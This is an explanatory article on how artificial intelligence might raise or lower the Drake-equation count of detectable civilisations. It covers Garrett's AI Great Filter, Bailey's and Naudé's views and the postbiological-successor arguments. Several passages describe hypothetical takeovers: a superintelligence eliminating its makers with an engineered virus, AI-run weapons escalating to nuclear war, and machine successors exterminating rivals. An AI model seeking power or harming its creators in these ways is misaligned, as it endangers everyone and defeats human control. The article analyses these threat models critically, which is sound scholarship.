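# Artificial intelligence and the number of observable civilisations: an extra filter, or longer-lived successors?

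## How observable civilisations are counted, and three ways AI can change the count

Estimates of how many civilisations astronomers could detect in the Galaxy depend on how often such civilisations arise and how long each one stays detectable. Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise or lower the number. It may destroy the civilisation that builds it, ending that civilisation's detectable period early. A civilisation may also leave behind machines that outlast it by so long that the Galaxy has more detectable civilisations than it would without AI. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have defended both outcomes, sometimes using the same words for different things.

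Here, a technological civilisation is any society, biological or machine, whose technology an observer could in principle detect across interstellar distances. A technosignature is a detectable sign of that technology, such as a radio signal or the waste heat of a very large structure.

### The Drake equation

The usual tool for the count is the Drake equation. The American astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting of about a dozen scientists at the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia, as the astronomer Seth Shostak recounts in the SETI Institute's *Drake Equation*. It multiplies seven factors:

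$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

$N$ is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are giving off detectable signals now. The factors are:

- $R_*$, the number of suitable stars that form in the Galaxy each year;
- $f_p$, the fraction of those stars that have planets;
- $n_e$, the average number of planets per planetary system with an environment fit for life;
- $f_l$, the fraction of those planets on which life appears;
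- $f_i$, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves;
- $f_c$, the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology with detectable signs;
- $L$, the average number of years for which they go on producing those signs.

Astronomers can roughly estimate the first three factors. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, puts their product at about 0.1 habitable planets a year. He assumes that roughly ten stars form each year, averaged over the Galaxy's history, that a tenth of them have a suitable mass, and that about 13 per cent of those have suitable planets, a share he considers optimistic. Nobody can do the same for the factors covering life, intelligence and technology. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, note that the plausible ranges for these factors and for $L$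 can span tens of orders of magnitude, and that published values of $N$ run from practically nothing to a civilisation around almost every star. They add that writers disagree about whether $N$ includes humanity, and think that it does because every factor applies to Earth too. The choice makes no difference when comparing a Galaxy with AI to one without.

As Prantzos stresses, $L$ in Drake's original equation is the length of a civilisation's radio-communicating phase. People sometimes misread it as the civilisation's total lifetime, which is a more consequential confusion. A society that lives for a million years but transmits for two hundred contributes only those two hundred years to $L$.

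### Why birth rate times lifetime gives the number present

All the factors except the last collapse into a single number, the birth rate $B$, which is how many technological civilisations arise in the Galaxy per year. The equation then reads

$$N = B \times L.$$

Drake compared the count to estimating how many undergraduates a university has by multiplying the number of freshmen who enter each year by the four years they stay.

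The same reasoning works for civilisations. Suppose one arises every hundred years, so that $B = 0.01$ per year, and each lasts a thousand years. The civilisations alive on any date are the ones that arose in the previous thousand years, so there are ten. If each lasts only fifty years, $N$ falls to 0.5, which means that the Galaxy holds one civilisation half the time and none the other half. Prantzos likewise takes values below one to mean that the gap between one civilisation and the next is longer than either of them lasts. Drake has favoured one new civilisation a year and an average lifetime of 10,000 years, which gives 10,000 civilisations at once.

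Lifetimes need not be equal, because only their average enters the count. This matters for machines, because a rare outcome can dominate the count if it lasts long enough. If one civilisation still arises per century, and nine in ten last a hundred years while the tenth lasts a hundred thousand, the average lifetime is about 10,000 years and $N$ is about 101. On a typical date, roughly a hundred of those are long-lived and on average fewer than one is short-lived, even though 90 per cent of all civilisations that ever arise are short-lived. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) concludes that a few long-lived technosignatures are enough for a detection and do not require a large population of long-lived civilisations, because a technosignature's longevity is not directly tied to that of the society behind it.

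*The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability* (2017) identifies the Drake equation as a case of Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. Under this law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each one spends there. The law holds only if the statistics of the process stay the same over time, and according to the paper, neither evidence nor general principle justifies that assumption for civilisations. Prantzos, however, compares the equation to radioactive decay, in which the number of nuclei settles where production balances loss, and argues that the Milky Way has formed stars steadily enough for the balance to be a fair approximation.

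The condition matters more the longer civilisations last. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models a Galaxy that starts with no civilisations and gains them at a constant rate, while each has a constant yearly risk of ending. The number present rises and is nearly level after about ten average lifetimes. That takes about ten thousand years for civilisations that last a thousand years, but about ten billion years, roughly the age of the Galaxy, for machines that last a billion. For such machines, $B \times L$ would overstate how many have had time to accumulate.

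### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

In the summer of 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" If there are many civilisations, some should be much older than ours and have had time to get here.

The astronomer Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, starts from what he calls Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He then estimates how long a species would need to spread across the Galaxy. He assumes that it sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and that each colony later sends out ships of its own. With no pauses, the frontier crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the colonists rest between voyages for about as long as a voyage takes, the time roughly doubles. The Galaxy is about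 ten billion years old, so a lack of time explains their absence only if the first spacefaring species set out within the last two million years, one part in 5,000 of the time available. Hart considers that too great a coincidence.

Hart argues that any explanation for the absence of aliens on Earth that relies on their behaviour, such as a preference for contemplation over travel or self-destruction in nuclear wars, has to hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history. He allows that one or two civilisations might have blown themselves up, but finds it implausible that all of 10,000 did. An explanation based on AI has to meet the same requirement.

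Frank Tipler extended the case in 1980 with self-replicating robots, which need no living crew. The combined claim, known as the Hart-Tipler argument, is that one expanding civilisation would fill the Galaxy within millions of years, so its absence is evidence against there being any.

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across space: the right star system, reproducing molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and an explosion of colonisation. Since nothing in view looks colonised, at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls whatever makes it improbable the Great Filter, which could lie behind humanity or ahead of it.

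The Drake equation counts detectable civilisations, whether or not they ever expand, while Hanson's Great Filter concerns life that lasts and expands. Much of the confusion about AI comes from conflating the two. Hanson remarks that the equation uses the chance of reaching the next step for earlier stages, but for ours it uses the time until the civilisation disappears, "and once gone it is assumed to never return." He also counts machines as a way of passing the filter, and includes small self-reproducing machine intelligences among the colonists he thinks feasible within a few centuries.

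An event can lower the Drake count, $N$, without stopping a civilisation from passing Hanson's test. A civilisation might broadcast for a century, build AI and be killed by it, after which the machines settle other stars without giving off anything we could recognise. That civilisation adds little to $N$, but it has produced lasting, expanding life, if machines count as life. Conversely, a society that transmits from a single planet for ten million years and then dies adds enormously to $N$ but never gets through the filter. AI can therefore serve as the Great Filter only if the machines that kill their makers also perish or stay at home.

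### Three meanings of "AI is an extra filter"

**Independent AI may be a further step that many civilisations never reach.** De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, calls the emergence of artificial intelligence an "additional filter" and suggests that AI's longer life may offset the filter's effect. In his simulation, a species must first become able to communicate across interstellar space and then pass a second, equally difficult hurdle to produce an AI that can do the same. A civilisation that fails at the second hurdle survives as a biological civilisation and is still counted in the Drake equation, so the filter keeps machine civilisations rare without reducing the number of biological ones.

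**AI may destroy the civilisations that build it.** In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys civilisations within a century or two, before they can settle other planets. He envisages disasters that destroy the AI as well as its makers. If the AI survived, his proposal would explain why radio signals are short-lived, but not why no machines have spread through space.

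De Visscher and Garrett can therefore both call AI a filter and still disagree about nearly everything that affects the count. De Visscher's filter cannot by itself reduce the number of detectable civilisations, while Garrett's almost inevitably does.

**AI may make a civilisation harder to see.** Garrett has since developed this idea too, in *SETI's blind spot* (2026), with a model that does not depend on a catastrophe. Between about 1930 and 1990, a small number of powerful narrowband transmitters dominated Earth's radio output, and most searches still look for signals of that type. Earth has since moved to large numbers of weak, broadband digital devices. If AI speeds up such changes, a distant observer's instruments will suit a civilisation's signals for a shorter time.

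The mathematics is short. Let a civilisation's technological level grow exponentially, $K(t) = K_0 e^{\alpha t}$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of growth. Suppose our instruments can detect technology only between a lower level $K_{\min}$, below which signals are too faint, and an upper level $K_{\max}$, above which it relies on physics or media we do not know. The time a civilisation takes to get from one to the other is the detection window:

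$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}.$$

Doubling the growth rate halves the window, while widening the range of detectable technology lengthens it only logarithmically. Garrett assumes a range of a million to one, as did the earlier *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025). With that range, the window is about 500 years if technology doubles every 25 years, but falls below about 20 years if AI brings the doubling time below one year. Garrett concludes that the window should replace $L$ in the count, an idea he traces to Carl Sagan in 1973.

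$K_{\max}$ is the model's weak point, because nobody knows whether advanced technology becomes completely undetectable. Garrett recommends looking for waste heat, which he expects to remain detectable whatever technology produces it. Automatic beacons and very large structures might also last long after the window closes. The model is therefore a better guide to how long we could recognise a civilisation's communications than to how long we could detect the civilisation by any means.

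"Filter" can also mean something that limits only expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes an argument by Popov that AI would make civilisations more rational, so they would not colonise the Galaxy for prestige or romance. The number of civilisations would stay the same, but they would not pass Hanson's test. The paper rejects the idea as a universal rule because what is rational depends on one's goals.

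### A formula for the count with AI in it

The Drake equation as people usually apply it has no place for machines that survive their makers. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, regard this as its main flaw: it tacitly confines technology to a subset of living planets, although technology can outlive the biology that created it and spread without it. The repair is to give the machine phase its own term. With AI included, the number of detectable civilisations is

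$$N = B\,\big[(1-k)L_b + kT + s\,d\,L_m\big].$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $B$ is the birth rate, as before.
- $L_b$ is the average detectable lifetime of the biological phase when AI does not end it.
- $k$ is the share of civilisations whose biological phase AI does end.
- $T$ is the age at which that happens, measured from the start of the detectable phase.
- $s$ is the share of all civilisations that leave a machine successor, meaning an artificial agent or society of agents that keeps itself going after its makers have died out or lost control.
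- $L_m$ is the successor's average lifetime.
- $d$ is the fraction of that lifetime during which it is detectable.

The bracket is the average number of detectable years per civilisation. A share $1-k$ of civilisations is detectable for the full biological lifetime $L_b$, and a share $k$ for only $T$ years. A share $s$ also leaves a successor, which adds $d L_m$ detectable years. The value of $k$ does not determine $s$, since AI could kill its makers and then fail, and a civilisation that dies of something else could still leave working machines behind.

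The phases can be added together because $N = B \times L$ holds for each kind of emitter separately. Grimaldi (2020), in *Demography of galactic technosignatures*, derives this relation for several kinds of signal, each with its own birth rate and average longevity, and sums the results. The same algebra applies to biological and machine phases if birth rates stay roughly constant over the lifetimes involved.

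Without AI the count would be $B L_b$. Subtracting that from the formula leaves the change that AI makes:

$$N - B L_b = B\,\big[s\,d\,L_m - k(L_b - T)\big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the detectable years that successors add, and the second is the years that biological civilisations lose. AI leaves the count at least as high as before when

$$s\,d\,L_m \ge k(L_b - T).$$

This is the offset condition. $B$ has dropped out of it, so whether AI raises or lowers the number of detectable civilisations does not depend on how common life or intelligence is. Those factors are the least well known in the Drake equation, and they can still change the total by many orders of magnitude.

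Each meaning of the filter changes a different part of the formula. If AI is only a step that few civilisations reach, the condition always holds, because $s$ is small and $k$ is zero. If AI destroys both civilisations and their machines, the condition always fails, because $k$ is large and $s$ is zero. In an intermediate case, AI ends every civilisation, one in ten leaves a successor, and successors are detectable for a tenth of their lives. For the condition to hold, a successor then has to last a hundred times the number of biological years that each civilisation lost.

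Reduced visibility lowers $d$ and shortens $L_b$ for makers who survive AI but go quiet. If a successor is visible only for a fixed $\tau_d$ years, as in Garrett's window, then $d L_m$ equals $\tau_d$, and living longer does not raise the count.

The formula makes two simplifications that can matter. One is to take the loss per civilisation as $L_b - T$, which is right if all of them would otherwise have lasted about $L_b$. If they instead face a constant hazard rate (the same chance of ending every year), those that reach age $T$ can still expect another $L_b$ years, so the loss to AI is $L_b$ for each. The two estimates differ by $T$, which is a serious difference unless $T$ is small compared with $L_b$.

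The Drake equation also counts a successor once, however far it spreads. Wright and colleagues observe that the Solar System already has one planet with obvious signs of life but four with potentially detectable technology, because probes are also transmitting from Venus, Mars and Jupiter. They estimate that in extreme scenarios of interstellar spread, the equation could understate the number of sites with technosignatures by a factor of up to ten billion. A successor that had settled a million planetary systems would add only one to $N$, although astronomers could find it in any of them.

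## The view that AI ends most civilisations before they spread

Garrett's 2024 paper is the fullest statement of the view that AI ends civilisations early. In the formula above, its argument corresponds to a value of $k$, the share of civilisations that AI ends, close to one, and a value of $T$, the age at which it does so, of a century or two. Whether $s$ is also zero, meaning that no machines carry on afterwards, depends on the type of disaster.

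### Garrett's argument

Garrett assumes that other technological civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI early in its technical history. In his scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every intellectual task, follows soon after.

Garrett then compares progress in AI with progress in space settlement. AI depends mostly on computation and data, and in theory it can improve itself with almost no physical limits. Settling another planet takes a great deal of energy and better materials, and the settlers have to stay healthy and govern themselves in a very hostile environment. Garrett thinks AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades and possibly centuries. He expects the same mismatch in every civilisation.

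Until settlement succeeds, a civilisation and its AI share one planet, and Garrett describes two ways this could go wrong. Rival groups may hand weapons and defence decisions to AI, which acts so fast that a conflict escalates far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps to global nuclear war. Or a superintelligence may find that it has no use for its makers, who take up energy and space, and eliminate them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, because living tissue is slow, fragile and needs a lot of upkeep, so the machine would gain little.

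His remedy is for a civilisation to settle several planets, so that if a disaster struck one, the others could learn from it. Remote outposts could also test new AI in isolation.

If the disaster has to come before settlement, a civilisation's communicating lifetime $L$ is about 100 to 200 years. *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, Garrett's article for a general audience in The Conversation, suggests less than 100 years. That is roughly the time from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, the date he gives for superintelligence. Both estimates are based only on humanity's timetable, and humanity has not yet had such a disaster.

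### The arithmetic

Garrett puts the product of the three astronomical factors in the Drake equation at about 0.1 and the product of the three factors for life, intelligence and technology at another 0.1:

$$N = (R_* f_p n_e)(f_l f_i f_c)\,L \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L.$$

A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two communicating civilisations in the Galaxy. If that count includes humanity, there is at most one other. Moving the date of superintelligence by ten years changes the number of civilisations, $N$, by only 0.1, so the estimate doesn't depend on a precise forecast of that date.

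The second 0.1 matters far more. Garrett calls it "highly optimistic" and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the true figure is one in a million, $N$ is $10^{-7} L$. Civilisations would then have to stay detectable for ten million years on average for the Galaxy to hold even one at a typical moment, so the sky would be silent whatever effect AI had.

Radio silence is also compatible with a much longer $L$ than Garrett's, even under his own biological assumptions. He points out that radio leakage like Earth's would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, and that today's large telescopes see too little of the sky at once to have much chance of catching a handful of stronger transmitters. If $L$ were 10,000 years, there would be 100 civilisations in the Galaxy. If they were scattered at random over a disc 100,000 light-years across, each would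 typically be about 4,000 light-years from its nearest neighbour, so current searches could hardly distinguish this case from a Galaxy with two civilisations.

### How nearly universal the failure has to be

Nobody has seen signs of a civilisation that spans many stars, let alone a galaxy. Garrett cites this absence as further support for his hypothesis, but it is much harder for the hypothesis to explain.

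His figures imply that 0.01 civilisations arise per year, or 100 million over ten billion years. If AI had destroyed 99.99 per cent of them, 10,000 would have survived, and by Hart's reasoning one expanding civilisation is enough to fill the Galaxy.

The table shows how strong the filter must be under different biological assumptions. It assumes a constant birth rate for ten billion years and keeps Garrett's astronomical factor of 0.1. The last column gives the chance of escape per civilisation that would leave a 50% chance that none has ever escaped.

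| Combined factor for life, intelligence and technology | Civilisations so far | Number present if $L$ = 200 years | Escape chance that gives even odds of no escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (Garrett) | 100 million | 2 | 1 in 144 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 144,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.00002 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.0000002 | 1 in 15 |

This slightly overstates how deadly AI must be, because some civilisations might survive it and still stay at home. If only one survivor in a hundred expanded, the top row would allow a survival chance of about one in 1.4 million, which still means that AI ends nearly every civilisation. The more often we assume biology produces civilisations, the deadlier AI has to be to explain why we see none. On pessimistic assumptions, civilisations are so rare anyway that there is very little left for AI to explain.

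*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) raises the general difficulty that nobody knows of a physical or biological basis for any single lethal effect that would work with nearly 100 per cent efficiency, at the same stage of a species' development, on virtually every habitable planet. The paper's nearest candidate is the gamma-ray burst, a brief and very violent release of radiation from a distant star. Even that may not be lethal enough, and it could strike a species at any stage.

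The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Sotos, sets two conditions for a technology to end most civilisations before they spread: virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations must discover it, and the discovery must almost always lead to disaster. Garrett assumes the first condition and, for the second, relies largely on a prediction that all civilisations will probably misjudge what AI does to them. *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024), a commentary on Garrett's paper, questions that "probable", calling it "so soaked in our own outlook". A reader comment below the commentary complains that Garrett assumes his conclusion and then fits the evidence to it. This is a bit harsh, since Garrett does give mechanisms, but it is a fair criticism of his claim about "all" civilisations.

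So what could make very different species, with different politics, fail in the same way?

Competition might lead civilisations everywhere to adopt AI weapons, because natural selection produces rivals, and rivals have a reason to adopt any weapon that reacts faster than the other side's. But the war Garrett describes requires several powers with arsenals that can destroy a civilisation, and a species that has one government or lives as a single colony may never have them. War can also silence a planet without killing everyone on it. If the survivors rebuilt within 10,000 years, the planet could repeat this cycle 10,000 times in 100 million years, and only one of those civilisations would need to spread.

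The takeover scenario depends less on the makers' politics, and Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, gives the better argument that it would be universal. Bailey, a data scientist at the US National Intelligence University, wrote the paper for intelligence analysts. He takes two theses from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so there is no reason to expect intelligent machines to share their makers' goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and power, and improve its own abilities. Bailey adds an analogy with the Neanderthals, who shared the planet with modern humans and died out.

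These are claims about agents in general, so if they are true on Earth, they are true around any other star. They explain why every civilisation could face the danger, but not why all but one in a hundred million should succumb to it. If orthogonality is true and any goal can go with any level of intelligence, then a superintelligence whose goals suit its makers is also possible, and some civilisations may manage to build one.

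Garrett's figure of one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at a time supports his view in one respect. None is likely to see another fail, so each faces the problem without warning, which makes it more plausible that one after another would make the same mistake.

### Other things that could end a civilisation early

Even if civilisations are short-lived, the silence does not show that AI is the reason, because the Drake equation includes only how long a civilisation is detectable, not what ends it.

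Bailey tries to identify AI as the filter by elimination. He reasons that Earth should be an average planet, so he rejects the idea that life rarely begins. This step is weak because anyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where life began, however rare such planets are. He considers climate change too slow, since a filter has to strike before an intelligent species can respond. He also discounts nuclear war, because humanity has already survived the threat for decades and the weapons are hard to make and tightly held. That leaves technologies that are difficult to control and whose risks people underrate, and he ranks AI first among them.

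Garrett cites a 2019 study that puts the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. At the lower rate, natural causes would end only about one civilisation in 435 over 200 years, so they cannot explain his $L$.

The odd inference concerns survivors' records. Take a catastrophe that has a 50 per cent chance of happening and spares one species in ten. Among the species still around to look back, only 9 per cent will find it in their past:

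$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 0.09.$$

Bailey is right that survivors underestimate such dangers. But that is a reason to think natural disasters are more likely to be the Great Filter, not less likely as he concludes, because they are more dangerous than they look.

Other papers propose different causes for the same silence. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) lists AI and robotics alongside nuclear war and what it calls the Anthropocene bottleneck, the danger that a civilisation wrecks the planetary environment it depends on. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a species without predators that has also invented medicine and contraception has fewer and fewer offspring until it disappears. In this account, its machines never become conscious and remain tools, which stop working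 once their users are gone. The sky would look as empty as it would after Garrett's war, without any AI having attacked anyone.

The most developed rival is Sotos's model of biotechnology, because it comes with a calculation. Let $E$ be the number of people or groups who control some means of silencing their civilisation, and $P$ the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. One actor gets through a year without doing so with probability $1-P$. If they act independently, all of them do with probability $(1-P)^E$. The chance that the civilisation is still communicating after $y$ years is then

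$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey} \approx e^{-EPy}.$$

The approximation holds because $\ln(1-P)$ is very close to $-P$ when $P$ is small. Setting $C(y)$ to one half gives the half-life:

$$y_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{EP}.$$

With a million actors and a one-in-a-billion yearly chance for each, $EP$ is 0.001. The half-life is 693 years, and the average lifetime, $1/(EP)$, is 1,000 years. After 80 half-lives, or about 56,000 years, one civilisation in $10^{24}$ is still communicating. Sotos puts the number of stars in the visible universe at about $10^{24}$.

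A million actors is far more than the two or so that Sotos counts today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. But he also finds that nearly 180,000 people authored at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and he imagines a future in which hospital staff worldwide write custom viruses to treat cancer. If some of those methods could also make a contagious weapon, $E$ would rise very quickly. Defences would have to work against every variant and be in place in time.

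Sotos also argues that every civilisation will want biotechnology, an argument Garrett does not make for AI. Evolution requires a process for passing on instructions, and no such process is perfect, so every evolved species has something like genetic disease. A species that wants to survive will learn to repair it, and whoever can repair genetic processes can also damage them. Sotos accepts that a civilisation can abandon a technology, but he thinks biotechnology is too useful to give up.

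With Garrett's birth rate, an average lifetime of 1,000 years gives $N = 10$, which no existing search could distinguish from Garrett's one or two. The model does not include superintelligence, but AI can still play a part because Sotos counts machines towards $E$ if they control a civilisation-ending technology.

However, his figure of one in $10^{24}$ also has a universality problem, because it assumes that every civilisation has the same $E$ and $P$. Suppose that one civilisation in a million is much more careful and has an $EP$ of one in a million per year. About 95 per cent of those careful civilisations would survive for 56,000 years. The surviving share of all civilisations would then be nearly one in a million, roughly $10^{18}$ times his figure, and almost all the survivors would come from the careful minority.

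The model also shows what kind of danger AI would have to be. Suppose AI poses the same risk every year, and civilisations last 200 years on average. It would then take about 3,700 years to reduce 100 million civilisations to one. If a civilisation needs only 300 years to establish itself on other planets, 22 per cent would survive long enough to do so. Garrett's hypothesis therefore requires AI to destroy almost every civilisation within a century or two of its first radio transmitter, because a constant risk with the same average lifetime would leave too many survivors.

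### The race between AI and space settlement

The view therefore requires AI to arrive before settlement in practically every civilisation, not just on average.

Civilisations may not always develop advanced AI before they settle other planets. Astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, two years before the first commercial microprocessor went on sale. Garrett writes in The Conversation that the goal of a multiplanetary society has lain dormant since the Apollo programme. So the order on Earth depended partly on human priorities, as well as on the difficulty of the two tasks. A species on a planet with weaker gravity and a habitable neighbour might well choose differently.

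On Earth in late 2026, AI is clearly ahead of space settlement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed with the AI company Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Nobody yet lives in a self-sustaining settlement off Earth. NASA is offering $10 billion in contracts for a lunar base, and SpaceX will compete for them, according to Osmonbekov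 (2026) in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*. Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants a self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten years and thousands of people on Mars within ten to twelve, as TMTPost reported in *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. He also hopes to take tens of thousands of people to the Moon, though Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, quotes him admitting that this is a rather outrageous number when only a dozen or so have ever been. Garrett is right that AI comes before settlement on our own planet, but if Musk's very ambitious schedule held, the lunar city would come about nine years after the forecast date for superhuman AI researchers, so the gap could be closer to a decade than a century.

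Progress in AI and progress in space technology are also linked. Garrett concedes that AI will probably be a key tool for settling other planets, and the more it helps, the shorter the dangerous period becomes. Companies already combine the two. SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the Moon, as Kovac describes in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, and in June 2026 the company unveiled a satellite that carries an AI data centre.

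*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* uses this link to move the filter. It argues that the decisive threshold is an industry beyond the home planet that machines can run, repair and extend with little help from living beings. A civilisation that gets that far can expand without sending settlers. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather within a day. The paper accepts that something stops civilisations before this point, but it does not have to be superintelligence. If AI arrives first and builds the space industry, it gets the civilisation past the filter.

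Another reader at Centauri Dreams argues that if people can reach a colony, a hostile superintelligence can get there first, since machines tolerate far more acceleration and need no life support. Distance would protect settlers from a nuclear war on the home planet or a virus that nobody carried to the colony, but much less from an adversary that can follow them. The race therefore matters a great deal in Garrett's war scenario but perhaps not much in his takeover scenario, where living on three planets instead of one may only delay the end.

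### What the disaster leaves behind

The two scenarios also differ in what survives. In Garrett's account, the war destroys both the biological civilisation and its AI, so $s$ is zero. A takeover leaves a superintelligence, which Garrett describes as especially well adapted to space travel, and so a possible counterexample to the filter. He infers from the lack of any sign of such machines that they are rare or do not exist, but offers no mechanism that would destroy them after a successful takeover.

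Bailey extends the takeover scenario into a different hypothesis. An AI that seeks resources and power might replace its makers and then leave its planet. He suggests that the Great Filter may be the "competitive AI offspring" of whichever species built it first, now crossing the Galaxy and exterminating any biological rivals that reveal themselves. This has an advantage over Garrett's version because it does not need every civilisation to make the same mistake. One early failure would be enough to end the others. However, the hypothesis implies that the Galaxy contains a very successful machine successor, and humanity has been leaking radio signals for about a century without meeting it.

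The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the self-destruction idea only briefly. He borrows a compact version of the count, $Npq$, where $N$ is the number of planets on which life can start, $p$ is the chance that one of them reaches humanity's present level, and $q$ is the chance that such a civilisation goes on to colonise a galaxy. We see no colonisers, so the product must be small. If $p$ is large, $q$ must be tiny, and Naudé suggests that this might be because every civilisation discovers superintelligence and is destroyed by it.

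In most of his paper, however, he assumes the reverse. He expects any advanced civilisation we meet to be a superintelligence that has outlived or replaced its makers, and he gives two reasons to fear it. It may strike first, because it cannot know what we intend or how fast our technology will grow. It may also want the Solar System's resources before someone else takes them. He acknowledges that both fears may reflect human ways of thinking, and that such machines might prefer to cooperate or to avoid each other.

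These differences lead to opposite advice. Garrett wants strict regulation of AI, although he suspects effective regulation may be impossible. Bailey wants governments to consider a global moratorium on some forms of research. Naudé recommends building AI faster because he thinks humanity may need it to detect and defend against alien machines. His advice makes sense only if machines commonly survive the civilisations that build them, and in that case AI is not the filter Garrett proposed.

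## The view that machine successors outlast their makers and restore the count

If machines survive the civilisations that build them, the detectable phase can continue after the makers are gone. Several writers think machines would last so much longer than their makers that most technological civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time would be machines. They expect $s$, the share of civilisations that leave a machine successor, to be large and $L_m$, the successor's lifetime, to be very long.

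### Dick's postbiological universe

The historian of science Steven Dick gives the fullest version of this view in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). He calls a universe postbiological if most of its intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood into AI, and he thinks ours may be postbiological.

His case starts with the age of the oldest Sun-like stars, which formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence usually takes about five billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth, the first civilisations could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our own Galaxy four to five billion years ago.

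Such civilisations would also have to last. Dick admits that humanity, the only example, shows only that a radio civilisation can survive for a century. He notes that an impact serious enough to bring down a civilisation may come every 300,000 years or so, and a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions of years. A civilisation would last tens of millions of years at most unless it could cope with such disasters, in which case it might last for billions.

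Finally, culture changes much faster than bodies do. The human brain has kept the same size and structure for 100,000 years, while technology has changed radically in a few centuries. Dick acknowledges that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution, so he proposes the Intelligence Principle. It holds that the main force behind cultural change is the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence, so societies will raise their intelligence wherever they can. A society that doesn't do so acts "at its own peril", because competitors will overtake it. The structure of the brain limits what genetic engineering can do, so Dick expects AI to become the main route to greater intelligence.

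He measures a civilisation's lifetime from the start of its computer age. If that lifetime is under a century, the civilisation is still biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years it may be a mixture of people and machines, and after 1,000 years it has almost certainly become a machine civilisation. He compares a biological phase of about a thousand years with a machine phase of about a billion and concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological.

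That ratio assumes that every civilisation makes the transition and that its machines last a billion years. If instead one in a thousand leaves a successor that lasts a million years, civilisations average 1,000 biological years and 1,000 machine years each, so half of those present at any time are biological. Dick's astronomy shows how old a civilisation could be by now, but it isn't evidence that any has survived that long.

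### The short biological phase

Seth Shostak (2017) argues from the timing of inventions on Earth. In *Introduction*, an editorial on the nature of aliens, he expects humanity to build machines with general intelligence within a century or two of its first radio transmitters and lasers. "We are engineering our successors," he writes. In a talk that Space.com reported in *Electronic E.T.*, he extended this to any society that invents radio. He expects people to merge with their machines for a time before machines replace them entirely, which he compares to putting a four-cylinder engine in a horse and eventually building a Maserati instead.

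If Shostak is right, searches aimed at habitable planets "may be chasing a very short-lived prey," as he puts it in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009). But he described one of his lectures on the idea as "a very speculative talk", according to Air & Space Magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*.

The British cosmologist Martin Rees makes a similar case in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015). He thinks inorganic intelligence may overtake humans within another century or two and then keep evolving for billions of years. Around a star older than the Sun, life may have begun at least a billion years earlier than on Earth. We would therefore be very unlikely to catch an alien intelligence in the "brief sliver of time" when it was still organic.

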